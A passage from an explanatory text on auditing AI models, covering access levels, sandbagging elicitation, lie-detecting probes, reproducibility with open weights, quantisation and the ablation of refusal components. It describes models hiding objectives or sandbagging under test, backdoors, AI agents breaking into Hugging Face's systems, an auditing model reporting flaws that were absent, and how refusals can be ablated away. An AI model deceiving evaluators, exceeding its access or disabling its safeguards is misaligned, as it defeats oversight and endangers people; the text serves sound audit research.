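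Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on bringing out a model's full performance, by training it on correct solutions to the same kind of task, instead of trying to prove whether it is sandbagging. This doesn't prove that nothing is hidden either, but it supports a narrower claim that others can check, such as "after fine-tuning on 16 correct solutions, the model solved 12% of the hacking problems". Oak's results show why the solutions should come from the same kind of task as the test.

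## What do open weights allow that an API does not?

To check a claim about what a model can do after fine-tuning, other people have to fine-tune the same model. Anyone with the hardware can try this on an open-weight model, but if the model is closed, a second auditor needs the developer to offer fine-tuning and keep that version running.

### Audit operations and the access they need

A developer can give outsiders more access than an ordinary API provides without releasing the weights. It can build a restricted interface, which runs an operation on the developer's servers and returns only the result.

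| Operation | Access it needs | Could a restricted interface offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling outputs | Ordinary API | Yes, this is what an API does |
| Reading token probabilities | An API that returns them | Yes |
| Reading activations | White-box access, or an interface that returns them | Yes |
| Taking gradients | White-box access, or an interface that runs backward passes | Yes |
| Ablating a unit | White-box access, or an interface that changes activations during a run | Yes |
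| Fine-tuning | White-box access, or a training service | Yes, though a service may limit the data and the training method |
| Comparing with the base model | The same access to both models | Yes, if the developer also hosts the base model |
| Repeating another auditor's test | The same version of the model and the access that the first auditor had | Only while the developer keeps that version and admits the second auditor |

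In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort most of these operations into three levels. Black-box access covers outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, a limited view of activations and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data. White-box access adds gradients, changes to the model's internal states and fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor can write as a formula. They point out that a developer can provide even some white-box operations through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers, or by inviting evaluators to its offices.

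So nothing in the table strictly requires a public release. But the developer of a closed model decides which operations to offer, to whom and for how long. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get only black-box access.

Even access to token probabilities (the second row) can make a large difference. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-token answer with a probability of 0.001. An auditor who samples 1,000 replies has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. An auditor who can read the token probabilities sees the 0.001 after a single run. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because the model can express the same content in many ways and the auditor has to specify each wording.

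Developers have reasons to limit access, because token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and access to gradients and activations makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of what evaluators do and similar measures from other industries.

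### The case against relying on outputs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which later papers on access build on. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which prompts they think of. Testing outputs alone has also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger). With access to the internals, an auditor can search for such failures directly, for instance by changing activations or fine-tuning the model.

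Laws and standards increasingly call for evidence from developers that a model has no hidden objectives. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that good test results can't distinguish a model with no hidden objective from one that hides its objective during tests, because both produce the same record. They accept that output tests are adequate for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain capability or treats two groups of people alike.

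The argument is conclusive only if the model never reveals its objective under test. If it sometimes does, each clean result is some evidence that the model has no such objective. The argument also applies to tests of a model's internals, since a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the objective.

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, and concluded that independent auditors lack the access that each one's claims would require. They describe their classifications as partly a matter of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

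They also answer several objections. One is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices rely on tests too. They reply that these products fail in comparatively well-understood ways, within limits set by physics or chemistry, and that nobody knows of such limits for advanced AI. The objection they consider strongest is that evidence from inside the model may be as fragile as test results and only look more scientific, so they ask for three kinds of evidence on each claim and would trust none of them alone.

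Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would supply:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on new examples
- an activation-patching result that names components whose ablation sharply reduces refusals
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training

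An independent verifier would then repeat all three in a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps the weights sealed while computing with them. The verifier would set the minimum scores in advance, work within a fixed computing budget (such as one day on a single high-end processor) and publish the result even if the evidence failed to reproduce.

This is a concrete proposal for a restricted interface, but it accepts only claims that a verifier can test on a set of examples, such as a claim about refusals. It therefore doesn't show how to verify that a model has no hidden objective, which is the case Seth and Sankarapu use to criticise output tests. They also concede that a developer could train a model to have a neat probe direction or circuit that contributes little to the model's behaviour.

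Two other papers from January 2026 support deeper access on broader grounds. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce missed dangers and false alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, argues that companies shouldn't be left to check their own work, and proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors at the first level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and says the third and fourth aren't yet feasible.

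These are arguments for access, and studies that measured what access achieves have had mixed results. In the 2025 auditing game, the one team that failed had only API access, but the other teams had the training data as well as the weights. In AuditBench, the most helpful tools worked on the model's outputs.

### How much does access improve an audit?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources together: access (how far into the model the auditor could see), data (the number of queries or examples), and compute (the size of the small network, or probe, that performed the audit). They trained a probe for each combination on three tasks.

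The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average. Seeing the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because this difference is defined by the outputs, so the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however much data or compute they had, because each false answer was a real answer to another input and so didn't look wrong. Detection improved when the auditor could also see the raw score and activations, because these had to fit the query too.

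The third task is closest to the audits in earlier sections. The probe had to distinguish lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the models judged whether statements were true, and some examples included instructions to deceive. The probe's input covered the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Activations from the layer nearest the output raised the AUC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With this one layer, 100 examples gave an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 examples without activations. With the layer and 3,000 examples, the AUC was 0.98. The benefit depended on the model, since the replies alone gave 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral.

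This is weaker support for white-box access than it seems, because the activations also carry information about the instructions left out of the probe's input. Goyal and colleagues accept that the probe may partly be detecting an instruction to lie. They then tested the probes on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, far below the minimum of 0.95 in the enclave proposal. On one kind of lie, the probes did best with token probabilities and slightly worse with activations. Adding training examples also often worsened the results on new lies, probably because the probes learned details of the lies in the training set.

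A small amount of internal access, which a restricted interface could provide, therefore helps an auditor a lot in detecting a known kind of lie but much less in detecting an unfamiliar kind. The first two tasks used classifiers with only five inputs, so their exact figures are weak evidence about language models. The study tested probes but not ablation, fine-tuning or circuit searches, so it covers only part of what the weights make possible.

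### Clinical models audited with and without their weights

Two studies from November 2026 question whether an auditor needs the weights at all. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks to predict death after a type of brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so the researchers could plant a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to describe what each network computes.

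Astra worked under three conditions. In the first, it received the weights as a list of numbers and had no tools. In the second, it could run calculations with the weights. In the third, it could run calculations, but its only access to the network was to query it for predictions. The table shows how often it recovered the planted relationship.

| Size of network | Weights, no tools | Calculations with weights | Calculations with predictions only |
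|---|---|---|---|
| 353 weights | 12 of 12 runs | 3 of 3 | – |
| 3,457 weights | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 weights | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The ability to calculate mattered, but seeing the weights made no measurable difference. The same was true when the researchers trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them.

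Repairing this network did require the weights, and Astra was worse at it. When the researchers gave it a calculator and told it which group was affected, it raised that group's predicted risk by almost the right amount but changed other patients' predictions more than it was supposed to. A simple program did slightly better at the repair.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) moved to models trained on real patients from a large stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, mixed these with eight clean ones and let Astra query them for predictions. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. But Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Of the reported problems the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set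 in advance. Most of those were real but small irregularities, and 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

These results refute the general claim that a serious audit always needs the weights. They don't carry over easily to language models, for several reasons:

- The stroke models have 25 inputs, which make only 300 pairs, so an auditor can vary them systematically. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible prompts of just four tokens.
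- The planted faults were common enough to find by querying. For example, the subgroups whose risk the stroke models underestimated contained 6% to 13% of the patients. A backdoor may respond to one prompt in many billions.
- The models returned an exact risk score, which is closer to reading token probabilities than to reading a chatbot's replies.
- The models couldn't recognise a test and behave differently during it.

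The second study also provides less evidence on weights. Liu and Yang added each flaw to the model's predictions from outside, so the weights contained no trace of it. They gave Astra the weights of only two networks, both clean, and it described them about equally well with and without the weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about 200,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the first study.

Having a language model's weights doesn't help an auditor who can't compute with them. In the first study, Astra had no tools and couldn't do the calculation it had planned, even though the model had only 3,457 weights. It instead used an approximation that was accurate only near one typical patient.

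### Repeating a test without permission

If restricted interfaces can offer most operations and some audits don't need the weights, the clearest advantage of a public release is that other people can check the audit. An auditor can publish the cryptographic hash of the weight file, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes. Anyone, including people who distrust the auditor or the developer, can then confirm that they have the same file and repeat the test.

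Open weights have already improved the evidence in interpretability research. Because GPT-2 small is public, Miller, Shi, Gong and their colleagues could all retest the indirect-object circuit, and some of them found weaknesses that the original tests had missed. Outsiders couldn't retest the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o because that model's weights aren't public. Finding similar features in open-weight models suggests that the effect is general, but doesn't confirm the original measurement.

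Auditors of closed models work under conditions that the developer helps set. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation that followed, in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Their findings may well be right, but other researchers can't repeat the investigation.

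Outside evaluators also often have little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The developer may then replace the tested version within weeks, but evaluators need continued access to it if others are to replicate their results.

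An auditor who uses an API also has to trust that the replies come from the model under audit. The manipulation test by Goyal and colleagues shows how hard a substitution can be to detect from outputs alone. An auditor of an open-weight model avoids this problem during the audit by running the model on their own machine.

Developers of closed models can also carry out detailed internal audits, as Anthropic does when it uses natural language autoencoders to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested. These audits may be better than anything an outsider could do, since the developer has the weights, the training data and earlier versions of the model. But outsiders have to take the results on trust, and may receive no more than a statement about them. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict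 OpenAI's own results.

To make an audit reproducible, the auditor should publish the prompts, the code, the random seeds, the replacement values used for ablation and the exact SAE or other dictionary, because the weights alone aren't enough. As earlier sections explain, small changes in these choices can produce a different circuit. Different hardware can cause slight numerical differences, so a second auditor should expect similar but not identical scores.

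### Shared tools for open models

Public weights let auditors share the most expensive parts of the work. Google's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Auditors who use the same SAE or transcoder can refer to a feature by its number and test each other's labels.

Hosted tools reduce the need for hardware. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features of open models, see the text that activates them and try steering with them. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service in the United States, runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change the activations remotely. It works like the restricted interfaces in the table, except that the weights are public, so a researcher who doubts a result can repeat the experiment on other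 hardware.

Shared tools also make auditors likely to miss the same things. If Gemma Scope 2 has no feature for some behaviour, every auditor who relies on it may miss that behaviour, and their agreement will look more convincing than it should. At least one of them should use neurons, probes or a newly trained dictionary instead.

### What the weights leave out

The weights don't include the training data. An auditor may find a feature that makes a model favour one company's products, but can't tell from the weights whether the developer intended this or which documents caused it.

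An auditor also can't learn from the weights how the developer operates. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see evidence such as records of computing use, incident reports, board minutes and staff interviews. They warn against judging a company's safety from its model alone, because harm can also come from poor security or from models used only inside the company. An auditor with a closed developer's cooperation could therefore learn things that someone with only a model's weights could not.

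Size is another obstacle. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and one with 405 billion takes up 810. Holding the weights alone requires at least two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each for the first model and eleven for the second. Computing gradients takes more memory, because the software has to keep the activations from every layer for the backward pass. Training an SAE requires further computation. Most outsiders can therefore make little use of the right to inspect the largest open models unless someone hosts the models and shares the dictionaries.

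Secure enclaves don't solve this problem for closed models yet. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small patching experiments feasible in enclaves for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they describe full patching on models above 405 billion as an aspiration. Comparing a model with its base model is also not feasible for now, partly because developers may not want to expose the base model's weights.

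A public release usually gives outsiders access only after the model is in use. They can study it for as long as they like, but if they find a dangerous capability, the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. An evaluator with a week of access before release may know less about the model but can still influence whether the developer releases it.

### Compressed and altered copies

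The file an auditor examines may not be the one people use. Companies and hobbyists often compress open-weight models by rounding the weights, which is called quantisation. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen reduces a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to about 35, but leaves only 16 possible values for each stored number.

Suppose a neuron adds 0.24 times one signal and subtracts 0.16 times another. When both signals are 1, its activation is 0.08. If someone rounds the weights to the nearest tenth, both become 0.2 and the activation is 0. Real quantisation methods are more careful, and many of the errors cancel out over thousands of weights, so the model's average performance may hardly change. But that doesn't show that the particular units identified in a component-level finding still compute the same thing.

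Rounding could also affect rare behaviours more than common ones, because people usually judge a compressed copy by its performance on ordinary text. A developer might even train a model to behave harmfully only after rounding, and an audit of the original file would miss this. The auditor should therefore repeat the main ablation tests on the compressed copy, with the same prompts and random controls. If ablating the same units has a similar effect in both files, the finding probably applies to both.

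Companies may also fine-tune models on their own data, add instructions that users can't see or filter the replies. Users usually can't tell which model file a service runs. If the service returns token probabilities, an auditor can compare them with those from the public file on the same prompts. Large differences would show that something has changed. Close agreement would make a major change less likely, but the service could still behave differently on prompts the auditor didn't try.

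Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and that the findings lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For an open-weight model, the conditions should include the file's hash, the numerical precision and any added instructions. Someone can check the claim that "ablating these heads removes the behaviour in this file at 16-bit precision", but the same claim about "the model" could refer to hundreds of different copies.

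### Inspection and the removal of safeguards

With open weights, an auditor can ablate the components behind refusals to confirm that they matter, but someone who wants harmful answers can ablate the same components and keep using the model. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk for activation patching on refusal circuits. Fine-tuning is also dual-use, since it can reveal a hidden capability or restore one that safety training had suppressed.

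With a restricted interface, a developer can check who the auditors are, record their experiments and withdraw their access. None of this is possible after a public release. Whether the benefits of open weights outweigh this loss of control depends on much more than auditing, including what the model can do and how easily people could get the same help elsewhere.

If users can remove a model's safeguards, its refusals are weak evidence of how much harm it could enable. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for evaluating models that users can modify. An auditor of an open-weight model should therefore also measure what the model can do after someone has ablated its refusals or fine-tuned them away.

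The auditor also has to decide how much detail to publish. A list of the exact heads and directions behind a refusal makes the audit easier to repeat, but it also saves work for anyone who wants to disable those components. For a small model with modest abilities, full publication is probably harmless. For a model that could give serious help with weapons, the auditor could publish the method and overall scores, and share the list only with other auditors who agree to keep it private. Anyone with the weights could still repeat the search, but it would take longer than using a published list.
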